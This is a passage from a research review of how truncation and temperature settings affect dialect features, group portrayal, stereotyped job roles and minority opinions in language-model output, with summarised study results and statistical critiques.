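Copula deletion, which should be especially vulnerable to truncation, was more common in GPT-4o mini's interviews than in the human interviews (633 against 355 per 10,000 sentences). This count is less reliable than the others because the program that detected copula deletion was right for 96% of sentences. That rate allows 400 errors in 10,000 sentences, more than the number of cases in the human interviews. Dunlap and McCoy also give no sampling settings in their account of the method. Their results therefore don't rule out an effect of truncation, but they show that something else strongly influences which features appear.

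### What would settle the question

No published study, in any language, appears to vary top-p and count dialect features in the output. The nearest equivalent is the experiment by Aina and Linzen, in which top-p at 0.9 made GPT-2 produce a less likely sentence structure about one ninth less often. That structure belongs to standard English, and many common words can lead to it, so the drop could be larger for a dialect feature that depends on one rare word.

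Studies that vary temperature offer only indirect evidence. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that temperature had no systematic effect on style in either language it tested, even between 0 and 1. This suggests that decoding has little influence on a text's overall style, but the measure combines many linguistic features into a few broad dimensions, so it could easily miss the loss of a rare form. *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026) compared temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 while creating data for a project that included Bavarian dialect. It chose between them by how often the model labeled its own sentences correctly (48% and 59%), not by the quality of the dialect.

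The conversation experiment by De Timmerman and colleagues could provide a direct answer if researchers ran it on open-weight models with top-p at 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, keeping the temperature at 1 and top-k switched off. If 7% of turns had a feature without truncation, reliably detecting a fall to 6% would take about 9,500 independent turns at each setting, though using the same conversations at every setting would reduce that number.

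To show that truncation affects dialect more than other rare language, the experiment would need to compare AAE features with standard constructions that are equally rare in the untruncated output, since truncation might reduce all rare grammar. If both fell by the same proportion, AAE features would be declining because they are rare in the model's output, not because they are dialect. AAE speakers would still bear more of the loss if more of their ordinary grammar is rare in that output.

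Researchers could also take real AAE conversations, stop just before a speaker used a dialect feature, and add up the probability of every next token that would produce it, before and after truncation. Habitual *be* usually has one such token, while copula deletion has many. This test would show which features top-p makes rarer at that point and which it makes impossible. Running it on both the base and post-trained versions of a model would show whether post-training pushes dialect forms below the cutoff, as it did with many of the uncommon words in the Gemma model that Awad and colleagues tested.

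## How groups are portrayed as sampling settings change

Counting dialect features shows whether a way of speaking appears in the output. In most research on decoding and social groups, researchers instead give a model an opening that names a group, such as "The Black man was known for", and check how favorably the model continues it. Because the prompt already names the group, truncation can change how the text describes the group but can't remove it.

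How often a model mentions a group doesn't determine how it describes that group. For example, a model might mention atheists equally often at every sampling setting but describe them more harshly at some. It might also never make a character an atheist unless asked, yet describe atheists fairly when a user brings them up.

The low-probability tail contains rare but legitimate descriptions of a group, along with slurs and insults from the training text. Cutting it off could therefore make text about a minority both less hostile and more stereotyped.

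### Sentiment, regard and toxicity

Researchers mainly measure sentiment, regard and toxicity. Sentiment is the emotional tone of a text. The studies of GPT-2 and similar models below measure it with VADER, a program that looks up each word in a scored list and applies rules for context. *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2021) defines regard as the social perception of a group that a text conveys. Researchers estimate it with a classifier trained on sentences that people have labeled. Regard can differ from sentiment. For example, "The woman was known for nursing victims of a terrible plague" contains several negative words but conveys high regard for the woman. Toxicity covers insults, threats and obscenity, and classifiers for it are usually trained on labeled online comments.

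Each measure gives a level for every group, such as the percentage of texts about Muslims that are negative, and a gap between groups. A change in settings can lower every group's level and still widen the gap, so a study that reports only levels or only gaps can mislead.

### More negative text, smaller gaps

*An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* (Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports the most detailed test. It used GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model from 2021, and the small version of GPT-2. Both are raw text predictors without post-training and are far weaker than current models, so the results are best read as historical evidence.

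Some prompts were templates such as "The gay person was known for", covering gender, race, religion and sexual orientation. Others came from *BOLD* (2021), a collection of 23,679 prompts for measuring bias, and were the openings of Wikipedia sentences about men and women. The researchers generated 100 texts per prompt at each setting and kept one sentence from each text. They varied *p* from 0.1 to 0.9, temperature from 0.4 to 0.9 and *k* from 10 to 2,000.

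Looser settings, which allow more low-probability words, produced more negative text. Across methods and measures, the correlation between the variety of the output and the share of negative texts was above 0.83. But portrayals worsened most for the groups that the models described most favorably at tight settings, so the gaps between groups shrank. The table shows two examples.

| Model and setting | Group | Negative regard, low setting | Negative regard, high setting |
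|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, top-p | Christians | 14.2% | 34.9% |
| GPT-Neo, top-p | Atheists | 37.6% | 45.5% |
| | *Gap* | *23.4 points* | *10.6 points* |
| GPT-2, temperature | Women | 15.6% | 28.1% |
| GPT-2, temperature | Men | 26.6% | 32.9% |
| | *Gap* | *11.0 points* | *4.8 points* |

Text generated at a high *p* portrays Christians and atheists more equally, but only because it portrays both more negatively. Whether that is fairer depends on what someone wants from the setting.

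Some rankings also flipped. With GPT-2 and top-p, Christians had more favorable scores than Muslims up to a *p* of about 0.65, and less favorable scores above it. With GPT-Neo and top-k, Black and white people changed places at a *k* of about 250. These flips are weaker evidence than the shrinking gaps. If each group had ten templates, as in the original set of prompts, each percentage comes from about 1,000 texts, and chance alone could move the difference between two groups by about four points, enough to reverse the order of groups with similar scores. The gap between Christians and atheists shrank by nearly 13 points, which is too much to be due to chance.

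To look for the source of the extra negativity, Dhamala and colleagues also counted words from a list of 4,783 negative ones. Raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of these words from 0.34% to 1.67% in text about Christians, but only from 2.26% to 2.63% in text about atheists. Truncation therefore removed far more negative words from text about Christians, which already had fewer of them.

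Looser settings may produce garbled text that classifiers misread as negative, so the researchers tested the effect of swapping words in 1,489 good sentences. Swapping half of the words lowered the measured share of negative regard slightly, from 23.89% to 21.72%, so scrambled word order doesn't explain the increase in negative regard at looser settings. The test is limited because shuffling keeps the original words, whereas looser settings introduce odd new ones. On 164 texts that people had rated as poor, the regard classifier agreed fairly well with human judgments (a correlation of 0.72), and the sentiment program agreed less well (0.51).

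The paper reports no clear link between negativity and human ratings of text quality, but its figures suggest there may be one. Seven of the twelve correlations were between −0.60 and −0.88, which means that better-rated texts tended to be less negative.

The study tested no *p* or temperature above 0.9. Without a run at *p* = 1 and a temperature of 1, its results can't separate bias introduced by decoding from bias already in the model. Much of the change across settings may also come from values like *p* = 0.2, which few people would use for open-ended writing. The study does show that, in these two models, very restrictive settings gave larger gaps between groups than moderately loose ones.

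### How a tight cut can widen a gap

The arithmetic of truncation can produce this pattern. Suppose a single word decides whether a description is negative, and researchers test ten prompts for each of two groups. In most prompts, the model gives the negative word a probability of 30% and the other word 70%. In a few hostile prompts, the negative word has 60%. Group A has one hostile prompt out of ten and group B has four. (The figures are invented.)

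| | Untruncated, or *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, negative texts | 33% | 10% |
| Group B, negative texts | 42% | 40% |
| Gap | 9 points | 30 points |

At *p* = 0.6, truncation leaves only the more likely word for each prompt, so the description that was already more likely now appears every time. Negative descriptions always appear for one of group A's ten prompts and never for the other nine. For group B, they always appear for four prompts. Both groups have fewer negative texts than before, but the model's small difference between them has become a large one.

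At *p* = 0.9, truncation changes nothing in this example because both words stay in the nucleus. Real descriptions depend on many words, so the change would be more gradual. The example still shows why results from very low values of *p* are weak evidence of what happens at the values people use.

### The same pattern in an earlier comparison

Sheng and colleagues had compared decoding methods a year earlier, using one setting for each. They generated 1,000 texts per group with GPT-2, its predecessor GPT and XLNet, another early model. One set of texts used top-k with *k* = 40 and a temperature of 0.7, and the other used top-p at 0.95. The table shows the percentage of texts with negative regard for four of the comparisons.

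| Model | Groups | Top-k, *k* = 40, *T* = 0.7 | Top-p, *p* = 0.95 | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Black / white | 35 / 24 | 46 / 36 | 11 to 10 |
| GPT-2 | Gay / straight | 53 / 18 | 53 / 31 | 35 to 22 |
| GPT-2 | Man / woman | 31 / 21 | 36 / 30 | 10 to 6 |
| XLNet | Gay / straight | 50 / 21 | 43 / 26 | 29 to 17 |

Top-p gave more varied text, and the results resemble those of Dhamala and colleagues. Across the three models, negative regard was higher with top-p in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and group. Of the nine gaps between groups, seven were smaller with top-p, one was the same and one was one point larger. Many of these changes are small enough to be due to chance, but the two for gay and straight people are large enough to rule it out.

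In the XLNet row, negative regard for gay people fell with the looser method. This is what the invented example would lead us to expect for a group whose most likely descriptions are hostile, since a looser cut then lets in kinder ones. It also means that low-probability words aren't uniformly more hostile than high-probability ones.

The comparison can't show whether top-p is fairer than top-k, because the top-k texts were also generated at a lower temperature.

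### Scores that reward saying nothing

On three other measures, Sheng and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Beam search, the least varied method, looked the least biased, followed by greedy choice and then the two sampling methods. One of these measures, individual fairness, compares the sentiment of texts generated from prompts that differ only in the group or name. A score of zero means no difference. GPT-2 scored 0.19 with beam search and 0.36 with top-p.

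The researchers realized that low variety could be producing the good scores, since a model that writes similarly empty text about everyone will show little difference between groups. GPT-2's texts for this test contained 845 different words with beam search and 3,443 with top-p. XLNet with beam search used only 217, and a typical result was "Raven is known for her work."

Randomness also distorts the score, because the study generated only one text per prompt. Suppose a model treats two groups identically, and its texts about each have a sentiment of +0.5 half the time and −0.5 the other half. Two random texts, one about each group, will differ by 1 in half of the comparisons and by 0 in the rest, so the average difference is 0.5. If greedy choice produces the same sentence about both groups, the difference is 0. The model is equally fair in both cases, but sampling looks much worse. Generating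 many texts per prompt and comparing the averages would remove most of this error.

### A result in the other direction

Das and Balke (2022), in *Quantifying Bias from Decoding Techniques in Natural Language Generation*, found that looser sampling settings mostly made text less toxic and less negative. They tested GPT-2 Large, two versions of GPT-Neo and three of GPT-3, using prompts about Black and white people. They generated 150 texts of 50 tokens for each prompt at each setting.

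At a temperature of 0.9, toxicity or negative sentiment fell in 44 of 48 comparisons when *p* was raised from 0.2 to 0.9, counting each model, prompt type and measure separately. At a temperature of 0.3, the scores showed no consistent direction, rising in 29 of the 48. Changing *k* made no clear difference. Higher temperatures generally lowered both toxicity and negative sentiment.

These counts are more reliable evidence than the paper's significance tests, some of which can't be right. For one correlation of 0.97 across eight values of *p*, the paper reports a 30% probability of arising by chance, but the correct figure is far below 1%. It also treats a correlation of −0.12, also across eight values, as significant. Das and Balke used these tests to dismiss the cases in which scores rose with *p*, so their conclusion that *p* has no effect at low temperatures is weakly supported.

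The conflict with Dhamala and colleagues is real. Both teams tested GPT-Neo 1.3B with the same kind of template and used VADER for sentiment. One found more negative text as *p* rose, and the other found less in three of its four sets of prompts at the higher temperature. The designs differ in several ways that could account for this:

- **Length.** One team kept a single sentence and the other scored 50 tokens. At tight settings, models of this generation often repeat themselves, as Holtzman and colleagues showed. If the most likely continuation is hostile, a longer text may repeat the hostile phrase several times, which raises its score. Cutting the text after one sentence removes most of the repetition.
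- **Threshold.** Dhamala and colleagues counted a text as negative at −0.25 or below on a scale from −1 to 1, which includes mildly negative texts. Das and Balke required a negative score of at least 0.5. Looser settings could produce more mildly negative texts and fewer strongly negative ones, and then both teams would be right.
- **Groups.** Das and Balke tested only race. If the likeliest continuations of their prompts were already hostile, a looser cut would dilute the hostility, as it apparently did for gay people in XLNet.

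Text length seems the most likely cause of the disagreement, because it would also explain why Sheng and colleagues' results agreed with those of the one-sentence study. In their fairness test, GPT-2's top-p texts averaged only 18 words, including the prompt. Neither team tested this explanation, but they could have done so by scoring the same long texts twice, once in full and once cut off after the first sentence.

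Das and Balke reported toxicity levels for each group, which were much higher for Black people than for white people, but they did not track how the gap changed with the settings. Toxicity could fall for both groups while the gap narrowed, widened or stayed the same, so the two studies don't conflict on the gap.

They also found that GPT-2 was more toxic with a beam width above 20 than with any sampling setting. This can still be consistent with the good scores that beam search got from Sheng and colleagues, because a method that writes the same hostile sentence about every group is highly toxic but shows no gap between groups.

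Das and Balke recommended a *p* of 0.6 or 0.7 as a compromise between quality and bias. They based this only on prompts about Black people and did not consider gaps between groups. A *p* of 0.6 also excludes much legitimate language. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that about 30% of the tokens in human writing fall outside the nucleus at that setting.

These disagreements are typical of the method. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2022) examined how the choice of prompts, measures, classifiers and sampling settings affects the results, and concluded that such studies can easily contradict one another. A claim that a model is biased against a group therefore means little without the settings used to generate the text. Dhamala and colleagues found that several earlier fairness papers did not report their settings.

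### Which jobs men and women get

Sentiment and regard scores don't measure the range of roles a group is given, which truncation could affect more directly. They can miss the stereotype in a text that makes every woman a nurse, because the text isn't negative in tone.

In the study of GPT-2 described earlier, Kirk and colleagues found that the model generated a narrower range of jobs for women than for men. At the default settings, eight jobs made up half of the results for women, compared with 16 for men. Waitress alone accounted for 14% of women's jobs, while the most common job for men, security guard, accounted for 8%.

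In an appendix to the paper, the researchers test whether *k* affects this. They report generating 1,000 sentences each for men and women at five values of *k*, with the temperature at 1, and using a program to pick out the job titles. The table shows how many different jobs appeared.

| *k* | Jobs for men | Jobs for women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 51 | 30 |
| 50 (default) | 228 | 250 |
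| 100 | 123 | 126 |
| 500 | 233 | 204 |

At *k* = 10, women had 41% fewer jobs than men. At *k* = 100 the numbers were almost equal, and at *k* = 500 women had 12% fewer. This suggests that a small *k* narrows women's roles more than men's, as expected if a few stereotyped jobs hold more of the probability for women. Portraying the members of one group as more alike than those of another is what researchers call homogeneity bias.

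The table is too unreliable to support strong conclusions, though. A larger *k* allows every word that a smaller one does, so the number of jobs should not drop by nearly half between *k* = 50 and *k* = 100. The default row may come from a larger sample, but the paper doesn't explain the drop. Another column can't be right, because it gives the five most common jobs for men 5.6% of the total at *k* = 10. Only 19 jobs make up 95% of that total, so the top five should account for at least 25%. The safest comparison is between men and women within a row, and only the *k* = 10 row shows a large difference.

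### Tests on newer models

Most newer studies vary temperature, and few vary top-p. Pandey and Chhetri (2026) did vary top-p, in tests of seven post-trained models available in July 2025, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They wrote more than 2,400 pairs of English sentences about Nepali society, each with a stereotype and a statement that contradicts it. In one pair, the first sentence claims that Dalits may not enter temples and the second says that temples welcome all castes.

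Pandey and Chhetri had the models rate their agreement with each sentence from 0 to 100, and counted a pair as biased if the stereotype got the higher rating. On a subset of 405 pairs, the share of biased pairs rose from 0.364 at *p* = 0.3 to 0.414 at *p* = 0.85 and above. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 had a similar effect, increasing the share from 0.36 to 0.43.

Random variation in the ratings could also produce this apparent evidence that truncation reduces bias. Suppose a model's most likely rating is 20 for both sentences in a pair. At a tight setting it rates both 20 every time, and the tie doesn't count as biased. At a looser setting the ratings vary, so the stereotype will sometimes be favored even though the model's probabilities are the same. More randomness pushes the share of pairs counted as biased toward one half, which is the direction of the observed change. Averaging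 many ratings per sentence would show whether anything besides random variation contributes.

A second test had the models continue the first six tokens of each sentence and checked whether the result was closer to the stereotype or to its opposite. The share of stereotyped completions stayed between 0.740 and 0.751 at every value of *p*, but this stability is hard to interpret because it is unclear what the share measures. The paper defines a completion as stereotyped only if its similarity to the stereotype is above 0.7. If 74% of completions met that definition, the average similarity would have to be at least 0.52, but the paper reports 0.222. The researchers must have calculated the share in some other way.

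Top-p also has no simple effect on bias in generated code. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation*, asked models to complete functions with names like "find_disgusting_people" and counted how often the code singled out a real group. For CodeGen-6B, an older model, the rate was highest at *p* = 0.8 and hardly changed between 0.1 and 0.3. It fell at temperatures above 0.6.

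Studies of temperature on other models give mixed results:

| Task | Model | Effect of a higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Llama-3.1-8B | Bias rate fell from about 0.51 to 0.43 |
| Writing code | Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model | Little change |
| Writing code | Four models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo | No consistent direction |
| Deciding court cases | Several models | Noticeably less bias at 1 than at 0 |
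| Playing video game characters | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fairness score up by about 5% at most |
| Rating the toxicity of text | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama | Less even treatment of groups |

The first two rows come from *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026), which also found that the quality of Llama's code fell from 0.71 to 0.65 as its bias rate dropped. The third comes from *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which found that no single temperature gave the least bias for all four models. The others come from *LLMs on Trial* (2025), *FAIRGAMER* (2025) and *When to Invoke* (2026).

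The studies probably disagree partly because they use different measures. *When to Invoke* scores how much a model's toxicity ratings vary between groups, and random variation raises that score even when the model treats the groups alike. But studies like *LLMs on Trial* test whether a person's characteristics have a statistically significant effect on a verdict, and noisier verdicts make a real effect harder to detect.

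Temperature is also an imperfect stand-in for truncation, because it removes no words. The small changes in Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 suggest that some newer models describe or treat groups much the same at any ordinary temperature. This may be because post-training narrows the range of likely outputs, leaving little probability in the tail for a sampling setting to add or remove. Researchers can test this on open-weight models by running top-p at several values up to 1.

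## Variety within groups and minority opinions

The most serious objection to blaming truncation for what is missing from a chatbot's output is that the variety may have disappeared during training. If post-training leaves a model with only one likely answer, truncation has almost nothing to remove. This objection matters for two kinds of loss that don't show up in counts of pronouns or dialect features. A model may portray the members of a group as all alike, and it may never express an opinion that a large minority of people hold.

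### Why post-training favors one answer

Ordinary next-token training rewards a model for matching the split of opinion in its data. Suppose 60% of people answer a question with A and 40% with B, and the model gives A a probability of *q*. Its average training penalty is −0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *q* is 0.6. Now suppose post-training gives the model one point each time a randomly chosen person agrees with its answer. The average score is 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*), or 0.4 + 0.2*q*, so the model scores best when *q* is 1 and it always answers A, even though 40% of people answer B.

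Many methods used in practice reduce this effect by penalizing a model for moving too far from its earlier version. But post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. This stage can also narrow the output if the examples are similar.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of variety through each stage of post-training in Olmo 3, a family of open models. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

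| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before it answers) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version was trained on answers from only two other models, which probably explains why it lost so much variety early on. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, it lost 78% of the base model's variety. Its vocabulary stayed varied or became more varied while the meanings of its answers became more alike, so comparing only the wording would not reveal the change.

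Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. This comparison can't be made for questions of opinion, which have no correct answers.

Every version generated its answers at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, so the differences between versions come from training. But the experiment can't show how much variety untruncated sampling would restore, which means it only partly supports the paper's conclusion that changes after training can't solve the problem.

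### How little is left to cut

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the concentration token by token using the branching factor, which is *e* raised to the average entropy per token. A branching factor of 12 means that the next token is as uncertain as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. Post-training typically reduced it by a factor of two to five, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a text. These figures leave out much of the tail because the researchers had already applied top-p at 0.9.

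When a model's output is this concentrated, truncation can't shift much probability, but it is more likely to remove a minority opinion completely. Suppose a base model gives an opinion a probability of 40%, post-training reduces it to 3%, and top-p at 0.95 then removes it. Post-training accounts for 37 of the 40 lost percentage points. But someone who asked 100 times would see the opinion about three times without truncation and never with it.

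Yang and colleagues also tested how much the settings affect accuracy on science and mathematics questions. The table shows their results at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Top-p, *p* = 0.9 | Untruncated | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, base | 72.0% | 63.5% | 8.5 |
| Llama-3-70B, post-trained | 77.5% | 75.9% | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 47.0% | 37.0% | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained | 57.5% | 50.5% | 7.0 |

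Truncation mattered much less for the large model after post-training, but the smaller 8B model stayed sensitive, losing about 20% of its accuracy between the best and worst combinations of temperature and top-p. The paper's summary understates this, reporting that settings barely affect post-trained models, with changes below 10%. The margins of error are several points wide, and accuracy doesn't directly measure effects on social groups, but the results don't support treating truncation as irrelevant after post-training.

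### Stories that make a group look uniform

To measure homogeneity bias, researchers have a model write many texts about each group, then use a second network, called an encoder, to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If the lists for one group are closer together than those for another, the model has portrayed the first group as more uniform. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) found that ChatGPT portrayed African, Asian and Hispanic Americans as more uniform than white Americans, and women as slightly more uniform than men.

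*Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (Lee, 2025) tested six models. Five wrote more uniform stories about Black people than about white people, yet the uncertainty of their token choices barely differed between the groups. Sampling could produce this bias if a model were more certain of its next word when writing about a minority, because truncation would then leave fewer options in those stories. Lee recommends that researchers work on training data and on how models represent groups internally, instead of adjusting the output.

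The result counts against a simple sampling explanation, but it is less informative about truncation because the study recorded only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Two groups could show the same uncertainty within those 20 tokens and have very different amounts of probability beyond them. For comparison, top-p at 0.9 kept 86 tokens on average when Garcés Arias and colleagues tested older models on human writing.

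Equal uncertainty about words also doesn't imply equal variety of meaning. Suppose a story about a white character is equally likely to continue with "sailing" or "chess", and one about a Black character with "strength" or "resilience". The uncertainty is the same, but "strength" and "resilience" lead to much the same story. Top-p at 0.9 would keep both words in each case, so the difference in variety would come from the model rather than the cutoff.

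The measured bias could also come from the encoder rather than the stories, if the encoder places texts about Black people closer together than equally varied texts about white people.

*Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4* (2025), another study by Lee, compared GPT-4's stories about racial and gender groups at different temperatures and top-p values. In the token study, Lee argues that adjusting temperature fails to reduce the bias because the difference in uncertainty is small. This explanation is plausible for temperature, but adjusting temperature removes no tokens, so its failure to reduce the bias doesn't show how top-p affects it.

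### Simulated survey participants

Some researchers and companies use language models in place of survey participants, which makes the loss of minority opinions easy to measure. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) ran studies with 3,200 people covering 16 demographic identities. They asked four models to answer open questions from the perspective of each identity, 100 times per question. The models' answers were less varied than people's on nearly every measure.

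One question was what it is like to be non-binary in American society. The models often described how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored. The human participants gave a more complicated picture, which included one person's use of both "he" and "they" and other people's misconceptions about who counts as non-binary.

To see whether more randomness would increase variety, Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.2 and then to 1.4. At 1.4 the text became incoherent. It contained more unusual words than human answers only because it was garbled, and it was still less varied than human answers on the other three measures. The models dated from mid-2023. The test changed only temperature, so it doesn't show what a high temperature combined with truncation would produce.

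Supervised fine-tuning is a more likely cause of the lack of variety than ordinary training, which the researchers blame because it rewards likely text. Their explanation is doubtful because the penalty in ordinary training is lowest when a model matches the real split of opinion. Safety training alone can't be responsible, because one of the four models, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, was trained on example answers filtered to exclude moralizing, and its answers also lacked variety.

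Jang and colleagues used a simpler task in which the answer was a number from 1 to 5. They took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different personas, defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The temperature was 1 and top-p was off. They repeated the call 50 times for each of 100 combinations of persona and question. GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times for 57 of these combinations, and it gave one answer more than 90% of the time for 80 of them.

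A real person would also repeat many answers, but each set of six demographic facts describes many people who disagree with one another, and the model reduces them to one view. The pooled answers were also inaccurate. Their total variation distance from the Pew results was 0.46, so 46% of the answers would have to change to match the public's. Basing the personas on the people who had answered each question did not help.

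Changing the settings made almost no difference on the 13 questions used for that test:

| Temperature | Distance from Pew results | Top-p | Distance from Pew results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.490 | 0.5 | 0.490 |
| 1.0 | 0.479 | 0.7 | 0.493 |
| 1.3 | 0.471 | 0.9 | 0.482 |
| 1.5 | 0.463 | 1.0 | 0.489 |

The same configuration, with temperature and top-p both at 1.0, scored 0.479 in one run and 0.489 in the other. Scores across all top-p values varied by about as much, so the test found no detectable effect of truncation. This is expected if one answer already has more than 90% of the probability, because every top-p value from 0.5 to 0.9 then leaves only that answer, and removing truncation restores less than 10% of the probability.

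### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

GPT-4o still had information about minority answers. When Jang and colleagues told it to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, it answered A in all 200 calls, but it correctly gave 70% and 30% when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call. Similarly, on the Pew questions, asking for the public's full set of percentages reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.22, so such questions are also a possible remedy.

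The model's raw scores show why sampling settings can't close the gap. In the task with A and B, A's logit was 14.75 higher than B's, so A was about 2.5 million times as likely. Top-p would remove B, but that would barely change the output because B was already so rare. Temperature divides the difference between the logits. A 70–30 split requires a difference of ln(70/30), or 0.85, and therefore a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allowed a maximum of 2.

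To test whether post-training was responsible, the researchers compared three base models with their post-trained versions on five requested distributions. The average distance from the request was 0.19 to 0.20 for the base models and 0.34 to 0.54 after post-training. The base models saw worked examples but the post-trained models did not, which could have affected the comparison. A second test avoided this problem by keeping the prompt fixed and adding the changes from post-training to a base model a quarter at a time. In Qwen2.5, the distance rose steadily from 0.198 with none of the changes to 0.459 with all of them.

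The problem is much worse in some models than in others. The table shows how often each model gave its most common answer when asked for a 70–30 split and when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100.

| Model | Favorite answer, 70–30 request | Favorite number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 42 (78%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 73 (11%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 47 (100%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 53 (89%) |
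| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 42 (91%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% | 1 (33%) |

GPT-5.4 came fairly close to the requested split, so a post-trained model can still vary its answers. Top-p at 0.9 would keep its less common answer, at 23%, but top-p at 0.7 would remove it.

In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) distinguished a failure to randomize from a stable preference. They asked GPT-4o the same question 30 times, either in separate conversations or in a single conversation that included its earlier answers. When the question called for a random choice among four options, the favorite's average share fell from 77% in separate conversations to 29% in a single one, close to the 25% of an even split. For questions of opinion, it fell only from 89% to 68%. Part of the narrowing in opinions therefore seems to come from a stable preference for one view, which is model bias in the ordinary sense.

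### When a higher temperature helps

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* that temperature can matter. They used Phi-3 Mini, a small post-trained model, to simulate how ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, would answer 193 questions from the World Values Survey. One version received a persona in its prompt, and the other, OpinionGPT, had further training on Reddit posts linked to each group.

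Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 reduced the average distance to the human answers from 0.235 to 0.213 with personas, and from 0.223 to 0.192 with OpinionGPT. Fewer questions received only one answer, but more responses were invalid. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, so the improvement came from removing the decoding bias introduced by the lower temperature.

The Phi-3 and GPT-4o results differ mainly in the size of the effect. Raising GPT-4o's temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 also moved its answers slightly closer to the survey, but the change could be noise. Phi-3 probably left more probability on its less likely answers than GPT-4o did, but its distance from the survey still shrank by only 9% to 14%. Reversing the order of the answer options moved the average response by about a fifth of the scale, so both versions of the model were still unreliable substitutes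 for people.

More varied responses can be less realistic. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) tested whether simulated people's scores on one personality questionnaire correlated with their scores on another as real people's do. In all three models, raising the temperature above its default made the match worse. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average error in the correlations grew from 0.254 at a temperature of 0.8 to 0.334 at 1.0. The test covered six pairs of questionnaires with 40 simulated people each.

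Both results can be true, because randomness can spread out the answers to each question while weakening the connections between answers to different questions. A simulated population could then have the right number of people with a minority opinion, but the wrong people would hold it. Giving the model a real person's earlier answers worked better. On one questionnaire, this raised the entropy of Llama's responses from 1.24 to 2.01 bits, close to the human figure of 2.20, without any change in temperature.

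### Where truncation can still matter

Truncation can remove the most variety from base models and models with little post-training. Olmo's RL-Zero version kept 93% of the base model's variety, and base models were the most sensitive to top-p in the accuracy tests. A developer who uses such a model to generate stories or survey answers at a top-p of 0.9 can lose minority outcomes that the model would otherwise produce.

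Truncation can also have a larger effect on open-ended tasks, though not in every model. Jang and colleagues asked four post-trained models five questions without answer options, 200 times each. Llama-3.1-8B's answers about the most important problem had an entropy of 4.81 nats, which is as varied as about 120 equally likely answers. Qwen3-8B's answers about its city of residence had an entropy of 0.38 nats, equivalent to about 1.5 equally likely answers. The higher figure overstates the variety of views because it counts many rewordings of the same opinion as different answers. Still, top-p could remove a substantial number of Llama's answers, since so much of the probability is spread over individually rare ones.

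Fiction falls in between. Karouzos and colleagues estimated that the 16 stories written for each prompt amounted to 6.9 distinct stories for the base model and about 2.6 for the Think and Instruct versions. Post-training caused most of that narrowing, but the stories still differ enough for a sampling setting to affect which characters appear.

Truncation is unlikely to be the main reason that minority opinions are missing from a heavily post-trained assistant's one-word answers. There is less evidence for longer answers. Jang and colleagues varied top-p only on multiple-choice questions, where an opinion depends on a single token, while a longer answer can express a minority view in many wordings.

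## Training new models on truncated output

Truncation changes the text a model writes but not the model itself, which still gives the removed words some probability. The loss can become lasting if developers train a new model on that text, because the text contains no examples of whatever the cut removed. If they also truncate the new model's output and train a third model on it, the losses can add up. Some developers deliberately use models to write training text. Machine-written text can also end up in training data by accident, because the web pages developers collect include some of it.

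### The twenty names over several generations

In the earlier example, four common names had a 20% probability each and twenty minority names had 1% each. Suppose each new model learns exactly the frequencies in the previous model's output, and developers always sample with top-p at 0.9.

| Model | Each common name | Minority names left | Minority's total share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 20 | 20% |
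| Second | 22.2% | 10 | 11.1% |
| Third | 24.7% | 1 | 1.2% |
| Fourth | 25% | 0 | 0 |

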